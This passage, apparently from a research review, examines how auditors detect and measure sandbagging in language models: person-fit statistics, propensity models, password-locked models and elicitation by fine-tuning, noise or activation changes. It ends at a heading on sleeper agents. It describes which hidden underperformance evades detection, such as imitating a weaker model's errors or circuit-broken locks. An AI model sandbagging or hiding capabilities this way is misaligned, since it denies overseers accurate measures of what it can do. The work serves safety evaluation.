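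An auditor also needs a cutoff. The textbook approach treats l_z as a standard normal variable and flags anyone below −1.645, which should flag 5% of honest test takers. But the formula needs a value for θ, which in practice is estimated from the same answers. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) cites a 2001 result by Snijders that l_z is then not standard normal, even for long tests.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the cutoff from data. They calculated l_z for 171 ordinary models and flagged any run at or below the 10th percentile, −0.87. The 10th percentile of a standard normal distribution is −1.28, so using that as the cutoff would have flagged fewer than 10% of these models. They describe the 10% rate as a policy choice about how many genuine models an auditor is prepared to re-examine needlessly.

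The rate may be somewhat higher for new models. The researchers estimated the item difficulties from the ordinary models' own answers, so those models probably fit the estimates a little better than a new model answering honestly would.

### How many runs the statistic flagged

The table gives the number of runs flagged under each prompt. The last row gives the 95% Wilson interval for the pooled rate.

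| Framing | Targeted | Triggered | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 11 |
| Persona | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Incentive | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All | 28 of 31 | 29 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
| 95% interval | 75–97% | 83–99% | 21–53% |

The statistic clearly works much better on selective than on uniform caution. The exact rates are less certain, because with 28 detections in 31 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from three in four to nearly all. The intervals also assume independent runs, but the counts of ten or eleven runs per framing suggest that each framing used much the same models. If so, the 31 runs provide less information than 31 separate models would.

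Under the plain and persona framings, l_z flagged 4 of 21 uniform runs. Among 21 honest models, it would flag about two on average, and four or more about 15% of the time, so these runs are weak evidence that l_z detects uniform caution. Under the incentive framing, it flagged 7 of 10 runs. A difference this large between the framings would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Models may have followed the incentive prompt less evenly, refusing more on some items than on others, but the published counts are not enough to confirm this.

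Selective caution stands out because it produces an unexpected mix of passes and failures. Suppose a model complies with most requests in one category and refuses most requests elsewhere. If it starts refusing everything in the first category, it passes many items that are hard for a model with its θ, while still failing some easier items in other categories. With θ = 0 and a = 1, each pass on an item with b = 2 subtracts 1.76 from the numerator of l_z.

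The targeted scope was also a favourable case for l_z. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose the category in which each model refused least, so caution could change the most answers. If a model already refused nearly everything in a category, holding back there would change few answers, leaving little for l_z to detect.

The results didn't depend on using all 196 items. With a sample of 100 items, the plain framing gave 11 of 11 targeted runs and 1 of 11 uniform runs.

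The formula gives some reason to expect similar results on a benchmark where holding back lowers the score, since an unexpected failure on an item with b = −2 subtracts the same 1.76 as an unexpected pass on one with b = 2. But a model might choose which questions to fail quite differently from how it chooses which requests to refuse, and the experiment provides no data on that.

A flag is also much weaker evidence than the detection rates suggest if few models hold back. If an auditor checks 100 models and five hold back selectively, the test would correctly flag about five at the pooled detection rate for targeted and triggered runs (57 of 61). It would also flag nine or ten of the 95 honest models, so about two in three flags would be false.

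Some honest models will have unusual patterns for reasons unrelated to caution. HarmBench uses another language model to judge answers. It was the only one of the eight benchmarks where adding a minimum success rate to the formula improved one standard measure of fit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest that lenient judging on some items may be the reason. A lenient judge can lower l_z by passing answers that were expected to fail.

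### Comparing θ with an earlier measurement

The second test checks whether θ has changed. The auditor estimates θ from a 40-item test and compares it with a value on record for the same model. The test flags the run if the difference exceeds the smallest gap that 40 items can reliably detect at that level. The researchers found this gap by checking which pairs of ordinary models the 40-item test could not distinguish.

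The test works well for uniform caution because uniform caution changes θ so much. Forty items with a = 1 and difficulties close to θ give a standard error of about 0.32, and the median uniform shift of 1.69 is more than five times that. Targeted and triggered prompts moved θ by only 0.24 to 0.35, about one standard error, so the test is poorly suited to them.

The comparison flagged 26 of 31 uniform runs (84%), including every plain and persona run that l_z had missed. An auditor who used both tests would have caught 94–97% of runs in each scope. The one or two uniform runs that both tests missed used the incentive framing.

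Fonseca Rivera and colleagues give no false-positive rate for the comparison with earlier results. An auditor who flags a model when either test is positive will flag at least the 10% of honest models that l_z flags, and probably more.

The comparison also needs an earlier measurement from a time when the model was not holding back. A newly released model has no earlier measurements, and a model that has always held back has only misleading ones. If model B had scored 30% both last year and today, its θ would be −0.85 both times and the test would not detect the holding back.

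Even a large shift from a model's past answers can only be evidence that something changed, and an auditor needs other evidence to attribute the change to willingness. Companies often provide access to a model through an online interface, and they can change the underlying system while keeping the name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found one service whose answers differed from those it had given two months earlier on 33.6% of the items in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthfulness. Ordinary variation would have produced a difference of about 2%. They therefore present the second test as a way to detect either uniform sandbagging or a substituted model.

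The prompts in this study were also not designed to avoid detection. In a post about the work, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that prompted models are probably easier to catch than models trained to vary their behaviour adversarially.

### A propensity with an ideal band

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wanted a number for the disposition itself. The usual IRT curve only ever rises, so it was unsuitable for propensities that can cause failure at both extremes. Their *bilogistic* model gives each item an ideal band from bₗ to bᵤ. A test taker whose propensity falls inside the band will probably succeed. Writing the propensity as ψ (psi), to keep it apart from capability, the formula is

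P = A × σ(a′(ψ − bₗ)) × σ(a′(bᵤ − ψ)).

The first logistic factor becomes small when ψ is too low, and the second when it is too high. The other terms depend on h, half the width of the band:

a′ = a + e^(1/h) − 1 and A = 1 / σ(a′h)².

A makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band. The adjusted slope a′ is steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the probability close to one half at the edges. With a = 1, the probability at the edges is always between 0.50 and 0.57.

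One of their items offers a researcher a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400, or a 75.2% chance of $515. The gamble is worth $387 on average, so $500 is the best choice. The propensity is risk aversion, and the item's band runs from −1 to 3. With a = 1, the formula gives a success probability of 1 at ψ = 1, 0.54 at ψ = −1, 0.17 at ψ = −2 and 0.04 at ψ = −3. So only a fairly risk-seeking model should get this item wrong.

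That band has no real upper limit, but its edge is set at 3 because the scale used to describe the items ends there. A model that always preferred certainty would still choose the $500, yet the formula gives it only a 54% chance of doing so at ψ = 3. This cutoff probably pulls estimates for extreme models towards the middle. On items that test a preference for red or blue, no estimate was further from zero than 2.85, even when the prompt called for the most extreme bias.

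If bᵤ goes to infinity, the second factor disappears and the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter curve with ψ in place of θ. Willingness could enter the formula this way, but there would still be only one quantity for each model, with no separate term for capability.

### Seven instructed levels

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues applied the formula to twelve language models and four propensities: risk aversion, the preference for red or blue, introversion, and *ultracrepidarianism* (the tendency to give opinions on matters one knows nothing about). They tested each propensity with about 350 multiple-choice items. Each item had two options that suited opposite biases and a third that was a poor choice for either.

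For each propensity, the researchers wrote seven system prompts, one for each level from −3 to +3. The prompts for risk ranged from an absolute preference for the highest possible payoff at −3 to an absolute preference for certainty at +3. At +2, the prompt told the model to take the safer option unless the gamble offered a massive advantage, for example an expected value more than twice that of the safe option. They also ran each model without a system prompt. Another language model, GPT-4.1, had assigned the bands to the items using a written scale, and it also identified which option each model had chosen.

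The items were meant to be easy, so that failures would reflect bias rather than lack of capability. This design is reasonable, but how easy an item is depends on the model. Comparing $500 with a 75.2% chance of $515 takes some arithmetic, or at least a good guess, and the smallest model had only three billion parameters.

The researchers then estimated ψ by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that made the observed answers most probable, and calculated the correlation between these estimates and the seven instructed levels. Of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, 37 had a correlation of at least 0.9. The method did best on colour preference, where all twelve correlations reached 0.9, and worst on introversion, where only four did. The three lowest correlations were 0.12 and 0.30 for introversion and 0.41 for risk aversion.

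### What a low correlation can mean

The instructed level isn't the true value of ψ. For the estimate to match the instructed level, the model has to adopt the level in the prompt, and the formula has to recover the adopted level from the model's answers. A failure at either step lowers the correlation between the instructed and estimated levels. If each step is roughly linear with its own independent errors, this overall correlation is about the product of the correlations at each step. An overall correlation of 0.6 could come from a perfect estimator and a model that follows the instruction imperfectly (1 × 0.6), from a poor estimator and a model that follows it perfectly (0.6 × 1), or from moderate problems with both.

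Romero-Alvarado and colleagues mostly interpret low correlations as resistance by the model, and propose using the method to measure how well models withstand such prompts. However, their estimates for each level suggest that the three correlations below 0.5 are each low because of a single level. Nemotron-Cascade-14B, the model with a correlation of 0.12, received an introversion estimate of +2.74 for an instructed −3. Without that level, its correlation is about 0.9. The other two correlations belong to a small Qwen model, which received estimates of +3.16 for an instructed −3 on introversion and +3.64 for an instructed −2 on risk aversion. Without those levels, both correlations are also about 0.9.

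A model that ignored the prompt should have stayed near its usual level, but these estimates landed near the opposite end of the scale. This could happen because the bilogistic curve falls on both sides. For an item with a band from −2 to 2, success is equally improbable at ψ = −3 and ψ = 3, so a failure on that item doesn't show the direction of the bias. Only items with off-centre bands can show it. If a model fails nearly everything, estimates at either end of the scale may fit its answers about equally well.

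Other results also suggest problems with the estimator. For introversion at level −3, GPT-4o and Gemma 3 received the same estimate, 1.44, with a standard error of 1.96 and no improvement in fit over a baseline. For o1 on ultracrepidarianism, one estimate was −13.68 with a standard error of 393. An analyst would notice standard errors that large. But GPT-4o and o1 also received identical risk estimates of −1.34 without a system prompt, with a standard error of only 0.02, although the fit was slightly worse than the baseline.

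Researchers could separate the two explanations by counting Nemotron's choices. If it picked the introverted option on nearly every item when told to be as introverted as possible, it followed the instruction and the estimate of +2.74 is wrong. If it usually picked the extraverted option, the estimate is right and the model did the opposite of what it was told.

Even a high correlation shows only that the estimates rise with the instructed level, not that their values are right. Llama 3.2 had a correlation of 0.95 on ultracrepidarianism, but its estimates ran only from −1.64 to −0.18, so it came out slightly prudent even when told to be as overconfident as possible. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues say the model may have been unable to follow the prompts or may have resisted them. The same model's estimates on risk aversion are also hard to reconcile. It came out as strongly risk-seeking, at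 −2.79, without any prompt, but at only −0.27 with a prompt demanding absolute preference for risk.

Errors in the bands can shift every estimate without affecting the correlation. If GPT-4.1 had placed every edge one level too high, each ψ would also be about one level too high, but the estimates would rise just as steadily with the instructed level.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how reliable such bands are. One language model wrote items for 28 propensities, each item with an intended band, and a newer model then assigned bands without seeing the intended ones. The two bands matched exactly on 30.5% of 8,374 items, and both edges were within one level on 83.2%. The errors were partly systematic, as the second model tended to extend short bands that ended at 0 and to trim long ones. It matched only about 8% of those short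 bands exactly.

Two language models can agree and both be wrong, and Romero and colleagues point out that the bands have no ground truth. They don't estimate any model's propensities. None of the 28 propensities in their study is willingness to use a capability, so an analyst would have to write a scale for it before measuring sandbagging this way.

### Predicting answers on other benchmarks

Another way to check a measurement is to see whether it helps predict something new. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a language model would answer an item correctly. One version used 18 ratings of the capabilities the item demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, and another also used the item's propensity bands.

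They first tried this on 360 questions about short passages, half of which the passage did not answer. The correct response to those was to say so, so a tendency to answer anyway produces wrong answers. They prompted the models to have a low, neutral or high level of this tendency, called ultracrepidarianism. Adding the band for this propensity improved the average AUROC by 0.016 to 0.019, depending on the prompt. AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so the classifier ranked about two more pairs in every hundred correctly. Replacing each band with its midpoint, which discards the band's width, lowered AUROC by about 0.01 to 0.02, because an item that demands exact neutrality and one where the propensity is irrelevant both have a midpoint of 0.

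The next test used twelve language models and six existing benchmarks that were not designed around propensities, including questions from the SAT and the LSAT. When the classifier predicted answers on a benchmark left out of its training data, adding the bands improved AUROC by 0.019 on average (p = 0.0068), with gains for ten of the twelve models. When its training data included other items from the same benchmarks, the average gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

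The bands help only on unfamiliar benchmarks, perhaps because the capability ratings are enough to recognise a familiar kind of question, and its usual success rate then provides most of the information the bands would add. The p-value treats the twelve models as the sample, but all twelve answered the same six benchmarks and several belong to the same families, so the gain is less certain to appear on a different set of benchmarks.

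The classifier also never received the estimates of ψ. Its additional inputs described the items and were the same whichever model it was predicting. The gain is therefore evidence that the bands capture something relevant about the questions, but not that a model with an estimated ψ of −2 really has that level of the propensity.

### Naming a target score

Neither study told a model to lower its score by a known amount, although researchers had already discussed controlled underperformance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a model could change its behaviour selectively while keeping a plausible total score, citing *AI Sandbagging*, a 2024 paper by van der Weij and colleagues.

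A prompt that named a target accuracy would test a decomposition more directly. Suppose a model scores 80% with an honest prompt on the earlier mathematics benchmark, where every item has a = 1 and b = 0, and a new prompt tells it to aim for 30%. The researcher knows from the honest run that θ is at least 1.39. An analyst then estimates θ from the second run's answers alone, and the gap recovered shows how close the estimate is.

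This design depends less on the model following instructions exactly than the seven instructed levels do. If the model misses the target and scores 45%, the honest score is still 80%, and the gap to recover is 35 points instead of 50. The multiplicative formula would then give an actual willingness of 0.45 / 0.80 = 0.56, compared with the instructed 0.375.

The researcher still wouldn't control which items the model failed. If it failed the hardest ones, it would look like a weaker model, and an analyst could not recover θ from its right and wrong answers. Benchmarks also usually put each question in a separate conversation, so the model can't count its wrong answers and has to aim for an average.

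Models may comply in an even simpler way, by favouring certain answer positions. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes a pilot study that looked for below-chance scores in small language models told to sandbag, but found that Llama-3-8B favoured certain positions instead. Under honest conditions, it had used the positions almost equally, with an entropy of 0.977 (1 means perfectly equal use). Shuffling the options can show whether a model's choices follow an answer's position or its content.

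A model that always picked the same position on a ten-option test would score about 10%, which is chance, if the correct answers were evenly distributed across positions. Its score would not provide the evidence of hidden knowledge that a below-chance score can. Its answers would also contain no information about θ, so an auditor could notice the uneven positions but could not estimate from these answers how well the model could have done.

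### Estimating capability and willingness together

Fonseca Rivera et al. and Romero-Alvarado et al. each fitted a single latent quantity, a disposition, to each model's answers on a set of items. Neither study estimated capability and willingness together. Capability mattered little in the caution experiment, since refusing a request takes little skill. The propensity experiment used easy items, which were meant to keep capability from affecting the result.

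On harder items, the single quantity would absorb differences in capability. Suppose the success rate is the product of an ordinary capability curve and the bilogistic curve:

P = σ(a(θ − b)) × B(ψ).

On easy items the first factor is close to 1, and the answers depend almost entirely on ψ. But suppose a model has an ideal ψ of 1 for items with a band from −1 to 3, and the arithmetic is so hard that it gets only 54% right. An analyst who fits the bilogistic formula alone would find that ψ = −1 or ψ = 3 fits this success rate well, and would wrongly report that the model is biased.

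To test whether a method can separate capability from willingness, researchers would have to vary both. They could test models of different strengths on items with a wide range of difficulty, and repeat the test at several instructed levels of holding back. The honest run would give each model's capability, θ. The method would then have to return the same θ at every instructed level, while its estimate of willingness fell as the prompts asked for more holding back. The estimate of θ should stay the same even for models that follow the prompts badly, because an instruction to hold back doesn't change their capability.

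## Password-locked models: a hidden capability of known size

A researcher who prompts a model to score 30% doesn't control which questions it fails. A password lock gives more control, because training determines how the model answers both with and without the password. It is also a harder test of a decomposition, since the model can learn to fail the way a weaker model does.

### How to build a lock

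Greenblatt and colleagues start with a strong model of about seven billion parameters and a much weaker one, such as Pythia-1B, with one billion. Both answer the same kinds of problem. The researchers then fine-tune the base version of the strong model on the combined answers:

training data = {(x, weak answer to x)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer to x)}.

Here x denotes a problem. Both halves of the data use the same problems, so the password is the model's only cue for which kind of answer to give. The default password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Of the prompts paired with weak answers, 20% contained no password and 80% contained a wrong one, so that the model would respond to this particular sentence rather than to any odd text around the question.

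The researchers locked models on coding problems, competition mathematics, critiques of faulty code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects. They first trained the weak model to imitate the strong one, because a small base model often doesn't meaningfully attempt the task. The locked model therefore copies the mistakes of a weak model that does attempt it.

The study used 10% of the problems to train the weak model, 40% for locking, 30% for attempts to unlock the locked model and 20% for measuring the results. Keeping the last 20% separate matters for a validation study because a model might remember the weak answers it saw in training, but it has to generalise to problems it hasn't seen.

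The lock yields both scores needed for gap recovered, from the same weights and the same items.

### Checks before the test

The researcher should first compare the locked model's score without the password with the score of the weak model it imitates. If the weak model scores 30% and the locked model 38%, some of the hidden skill is leaking through, and an estimator may pick up that leak. Greenblatt and colleagues found such leaks in models with a separate password for each domain. Compared with single-password models, these models did better without the password and worse with it, especially when the domains were hard to tell apart, as with difficulty levels in mathematics.

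Locking may also damage the skill. Suppose the strong model scored 84% before locking and the locked model scores 80% with the password. The four-point drop is probably a real loss, and no estimator should get credit for restoring it, so the formula uses 80% as the true score.

The gap must also be large enough to measure. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) accepted a trained lock only if accuracy differed by at least 20 percentage points between the two conditions. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) required a gap of at least 10 points on one task and a significant result on McNemar's test with 100 questions. It also required that the password contain no information about how to solve the task.

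McNemar's test uses only the questions that a model gets right in one condition and wrong in the other. If the model gets 15 questions right only with the password and 5 right only without it, the difference is 10 questions and the exact p-value is about 0.04. If the counts are 30 and 20, the difference is still 10 questions, but p is about 0.2, because a difference of that size is more likely to arise by chance when more answers change.

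Even a significant 10-point gap is awkward for validation, because a five-point error in the estimated score changes gap recovered by 0.5, compared with 0.1 for a 50-point gap.

### What the answers without the password can reveal

If the imitation is perfect, the locked model has the same probability of success as the weak model on every item. As with the simulated model that shifted itself down, no analysis of right and wrong answers can distinguish the two. An estimator that is accurate for the weak model will return the same θ for the locked model, along with full willingness, so the gap recovered will be about zero. An estimator that returned a higher θ for the locked model would also overestimate the weak model's θ.

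In practice, models imitate imperfectly. Greenblatt and colleagues tried to unlock password-locked models by fine-tuning them on answers from Llama-7B, a mediocre model, and the resulting models were more accurate than Llama-7B itself. They suggest that imitating all of Llama-7B's errors may have been too hard for the locked models. Locking could leave traces of the hidden skill for the same reason.

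The traces may be small, however. Taylor and colleagues found sandbagging harder to detect in models trained on the outputs of a real weaker model than in models trained on answers produced under an instruction to underperform. Their auditors read transcripts and tried prompts, among other methods, but did not fit a latent-variable model. Fitting one to thousands of items might reveal patterns that a reader would miss.

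A trace can also lead to an estimate that is too high. For example, on the earlier items with difficulties −2, 0 and 2, a weak model with θ = −0.7 passes 79%, 33% and 6%. If the locked model has learned how often the weak model succeeds but not on which items, it passes 39% at every difficulty. The mixture formula with c = 0 fits this flat curve best with π = 0.39 and a very large θ, which implies a score of 100% with full effort. If the true score is 79%, gap recovered is about 1.5.

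Other signs of holding back, such as a prompted Llama-3-8B's habit of favouring certain answer positions, may disappear in the same way. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* acknowledges that a sufficiently sophisticated model could imitate both a given accuracy and an honest distribution of answers.

A lock that produces random answers is easier to notice, but it makes the hidden capability no easier to measure. On four-option questions, the model gets 25% right at every difficulty, including on items that almost any model passes. In the mixture formula, π is then 0 and θ drops out, so the answers contain no information about capability. With a standard normal prior, the software would still return θ = 0, the value for an average model, which corresponds to a score of 50% on these items. If the true score is 79%, the software would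 appear to recover 0.46 of the gap between 25% and 79%, but that figure would come entirely from the prior.

Deliberately wrong answers reveal much more about the hidden capability. For one of their locks, Tan and colleagues trained a model on 240 science questions. Each question appeared twice, with the correct letter when the password was present and a wrong letter when it was absent. Suppose such a model knows 73% of the answers and guesses the rest, for an honest score of 80%. If it avoids every answer it knows, it scores only 6.7%. Applied to that score, the earlier calculation for below-chance scores gives 80%, so it recovers the whole gap without curve fitting.

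That success would not be evidence about models that imitate weaker ones. Training on wrong letters also doesn't guarantee a below-chance score. When Tan and colleagues trained locks on Mistral-7B at their usual learning rate, the locked models gave the same letter every time, which scores about 25% on a balanced test. A validation study should therefore report results separately for each kind of lock.

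### A full validation test

The data form a *response matrix*, with a row for each model in each condition and a column for each item. Most rows should come from ordinary models unrelated to the lock. The analyst uses these *calibration models* to estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination. The analyst should exclude the locked model, the weak model it imitates and close relatives of either from this set, because their failures could influence the difficulty estimates used to judge them.

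The calibration should also be checked. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split their models into two halves and fitted each half separately. On AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the 25 items that discriminated best in one half kept only 28% of their fitted discrimination in the other. Priors on the item parameters raised this to 68%. Without such priors, a decomposition that relies on a few very discriminating items could give wrong results.

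The analyst then holds the item parameters fixed and estimates the quantities for each test model, as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) does when it estimates the ability of a language model outside the original fit. The test models should include:

- the locked model without its password,
- the weak model that it imitates,
- other weak models of similar accuracy,
- models with harmless fine-tuning.

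Testing the method on weak models measures how much it overstates capability when nothing is hidden, and testing it on harmlessly fine-tuned models checks whether it misclassifies the effects of training as unwillingness. Taylor and colleagues used harmlessly fine-tuned models as controls. These models could have odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, but could not lose more than five points on any task in the test.

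The analyst must not have the password, the answers the models give with it, or any label showing which test models are locked. The analyst should also choose the formula, the priors and the value of c before seeing the test models' answers. Otherwise the analyst could easily try several decompositions and report the one that happens to raise the locked model's estimated capability.

The analyst converts each test model's estimated θ into an expected full-effort score by averaging σ(a(θ − b)) over the items. The researcher who holds the password then calculates the gap recovered for the locked model and the overstatement, in percentage points, for each control.

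Researchers should test on more than one locked model, however many items the test contains. Tan and colleagues trained each of their locks with five random seeds, and one of their unlocking methods worked on only three of the five Mistral-7B password locks. A study with a single seed could have reported complete success or complete failure. Researchers should also vary the weak model that the lock imitates, since a weak model closer in strength to the hidden one leaves a smaller gap between locked and unlocked performance.

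This test appears not to have been published. A search of arXiv in late 2026 found no study that fitted capability and willingness jointly to password-locked models. The search did not cover other databases and may have missed work that uses different terms.

### A worked example with invented numbers

All numbers in this example are invented. The test has 300 items, all with a = 1, split equally among difficulties −2, 0 and 2. The analyst fits the mixture formula with c = 0, so π is the estimated willingness.

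| Test model | Passes at b = −2, 0, 2 | Score | Estimated θ | Estimated π | Estimated score with full effort | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked, no password | 70, 40, 10 | 40% | 0 | 0.8 | 50% | 79% |
| Weak model it imitates | 79, 33, 6 | 39% | −0.7 | 1 | 39% | 39% |
| Harmlessly fine-tuned | 86, 66, 24 | 59% | 1 | 0.9 | 65% | 59% |

With its password, the locked model passes 98, 88 and 50 items, for a score of 79%. Gap recovered is (50 − 40) / (79 − 40) = 0.26. The estimator detects some of the hidden skill because, without the password, the locked model passes fewer easy items and more hard ones than the model it imitates, but it misses about three quarters of the gap.

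If the item difficulties are right, an honest model would fit its curve this badly less than 1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. An error in the difficulties could produce the same pattern, but it should also affect the weak model's estimate. That estimate was correct, which strengthens the case for a real trace.

The harmlessly fine-tuned model garbles its answer format on a tenth of the items. The formula counts these errors as unwillingness and so overstates the model's score by six points. If it overstated another harmlessly fine-tuned model's score by ten points, the locked model's ten-point rise would no longer be convincing evidence of a hidden capability.

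### Opening the lock with demonstrations and rewards

When the answers a model gives without the password contain little information, an analyst can add rows from the same model after elicitation. Fine-tuning is the best-studied form of elicitation. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their locked models on correct solutions without the password. On tasks with long answers, a single solution often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 solutions did little better than four. On MMLU, recovery took a few hundred solutions, perhaps because a single answer letter contains less information and is easier to memorise.

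The quality of the demonstrations limited the results. Fine-tuning on Llama-7B's answers left the models below their with-password scores, no matter how many answers the researchers used. On code critiques, even reference solutions left a large gap, but training on samples from the strong model nearly closed it. An evaluator who relies on poor demonstrations could therefore underestimate the model considerably.

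Demonstrations from one domain usually unlocked other domains too. This was true even of models with a different password for each domain, although results on MMLU varied by subject.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to recognise correct answers but no demonstrations. They used *expert iteration*, repeatedly training the model on its own best attempts at problems. Each of the 50 rounds kept 64 of 640 attempts. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques if the weak model it imitated was good enough. In mathematics, a model imitating Pythia-1B almost never produced a correct solution to reward, so it learned much less. A model locked to produce random text learned nothing useful.

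In a control experiment, fine-tuning on the weak model's own answers, which contain no new skill, slightly raised accuracy on two of the four tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues consider the effect too small to explain the large gains from good demonstrations. But it shows that training can partly unlock a model even without them, so a rise of a few points in any of these results doesn't show that the demonstrations caused it.

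Taylor and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one correct demonstration restored full performance in every sandbagging model but sometimes improved benign models too. Attributing the whole improvement to willingness would misclassify those benign models. The analyst therefore needs to run the same fine-tuning on the controls and allow θ to change during training.

*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (Ryd and colleagues, 2026) uses fine-tuning on weak demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning, according to Tan and colleagues. Greenblatt and colleagues had already found that a similar combination often reached high accuracy in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone.

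### Prompts, noise and changes inside the model

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* compares several methods on four Mistral models with locks from Hofstätter and colleagues' *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Two have ordinary password locks. The other two are *circuit-broken*, which means they were trained further so that their internal states move away from their original values when the password is absent. The table gives accuracy in per cent after each method.

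| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Noise in the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
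| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

Simple prompts did better than fine-tuning on both ordinary locks, which seems to conflict with Greenblatt and colleagues' results. This may be partly because the newer paper includes comparisons with as few as four and sixteen demonstrations, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred on MMLU. They also trained their MMLU lock differently, on prompts that already contained a solved example, and they stress that any elicitation result depends on the lock as well as the method.

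Fine-tuning results also varied widely between trials. Five trials of full fine-tuning on the locked base model averaged 28%, with a spread of ±17 points. An evaluator who ran only one trial could have concluded that the model had almost no hidden skill or a good deal of it.

The last method in the table adjusts *attention heads*, the components that combine information from different parts of a model's input. The researchers choose heads whose activity becomes less connected to that of related heads when the model sandbags. They train a small correction for each, using correct demonstrations but not the password. Of the methods that change the model's internals, this one gave the best result on three of the four models, and its results on the ordinary locks varied much less between trials.

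*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice et al., 2025) proposes adding small random numbers to all of a model's weights and looking for a rise in accuracy, because noise may disrupt the sandbagging before it damages the skill. In the newer comparison, noise injection performed worst of all the methods on the four trained locks. On models prompted to sandbag, it changed MMLU accuracy by +8.8, +29.2, −1.4 and +24.2 points, depending on the model.

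Noise doesn't fit easily into the additive formula, because it can raise willingness and lower capability at the same time. But random changes to the weights are unlikely to teach a model chemistry. So if noise raises a score clearly above the original, even after the evaluator allows for trying many noise levels, the higher score is a reasonable lower bound on what the model could do. If the score doesn't rise, that is weak evidence that nothing is hidden.

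### Replacing the model's internal signal

Tan and colleagues propose a causal account of sandbagging in which early layers encode an intention to underperform in the model's internal state, and a later layer reads it and determines the answer. They tested this on three models with seven to eight billion parameters, using easy multiple-choice science questions. They made the models underperform through prompting, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and circuit breaking.

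For each layer, they averaged the internal state over 40 questions when the model answered honestly, did the same when it held back, and took the difference between the averages as a direction. In a new locked run, they replaced the state's component along that direction with its average value from the honest answers. This can fail if they intervene at too early a layer, because later layers can reintroduce the intention to hold back, or at too late a layer, because the answer is already determined.

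They scored the method with the formula for gap recovered. Changing one layer recovered at least 0.7 of the gap in 28 of 33 prompted, fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained runs, and the median over all 33 was 0.96. It failed in all 15 circuit-broken runs. Their explanation is that circuit breaking changes the whole internal state through many layers, so a correction along one direction is not enough.

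These figures do not come from a blind evaluation, because the researchers needed runs in which the model answered honestly to find the direction. For a password lock, that means runs with the password. An analyst who used the same intervention as an extra row would therefore be relying on the password, which the validation test withholds. Tan and colleagues leave open whether someone could construct the intervention from correct answers alone.

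A second intervention stores the internal activations that the password produces and inserts them into runs without the password. This recovered the full gap on both the fine-tuned and the circuit-broken password locks. The result is almost mathematically guaranteed, because inserting the activations has the same effect as putting the password in the prompt.

Activations from a wrong password, an unrelated string with the same delimiters, also recovered nearly the whole gap, while the correct string without its delimiters recovered only 0.6 to 0.7 of it. These locks evidently responded more to the password's form than to its exact content. In a blind validation, the researcher should therefore test wrong passwords too, because the secret may be easier to guess than it looks.

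### What a decomposition could add to partial elicitation

When elicitation succeeds completely, the new score measures the capability, so the evaluator has little need for a decomposition. A decomposition would be more useful when elicitation unlocks the model only some of the time.

In another invented example with the same 300 items, the model imitates a weak model with θ = −0.7 when it isn't given the password, and its hidden capability is θ = 2. After a few demonstrations, it uses its full skill on a random half of the items and keeps imitating the weak model on the rest. It should then pass about 88, 61 and 28 items at the three difficulties, for a score of 59%. Measured by score alone, the demonstrations recover half of the gap between the weak model's 39% and the 79% expected at full skill.

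The pattern contains more information than the score. An honest model that scored 59% would pass about 93 easy items and 20 hard ones. The analyst already knows the weak curve from the run without the password and can fit

P = πσ(θ − b) + (1 − π)σ(θ_weak − b),

where π is now the share of items on which elicitation worked and a = 1. Subtracting the weak curve leaves gains of about 10 points on the easy items and 22 on the hard ones. The ratio of these gains determines θ, because π cancels, and the size of the gains then gives π. With enough items, the fit would return θ = 2 and π = 0.5, and so recover the whole gap.

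This depends on how elicitation fails. If the few demonstrations had instead raised the model's performance evenly to that of an honest model with θ = 0.6, it would also have scored about 59%, but its answers would have followed an ordinary curve. The same fit would return θ = 0.6 and π = 1, missing half of the gap. Researchers could find out which pattern is more common by fine-tuning locked models on one, two, four or more demonstrations, recording every answer, and comparing the fitted θ at each stage with the capability the password reveals.

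## Backdoored models and blinded audits: when the evaluator does not know where to look

A password-locked model underperforms in almost every test, because nobody types the password by accident. By contrast, a backdoored model that hides a capability answers as well as it can until its trigger appears, so a test without the trigger contains no underperformance. The builder knows the trigger, but the evaluator has only one set of answers and can't tell whether the trigger affected any of them.

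### Sleeper agents

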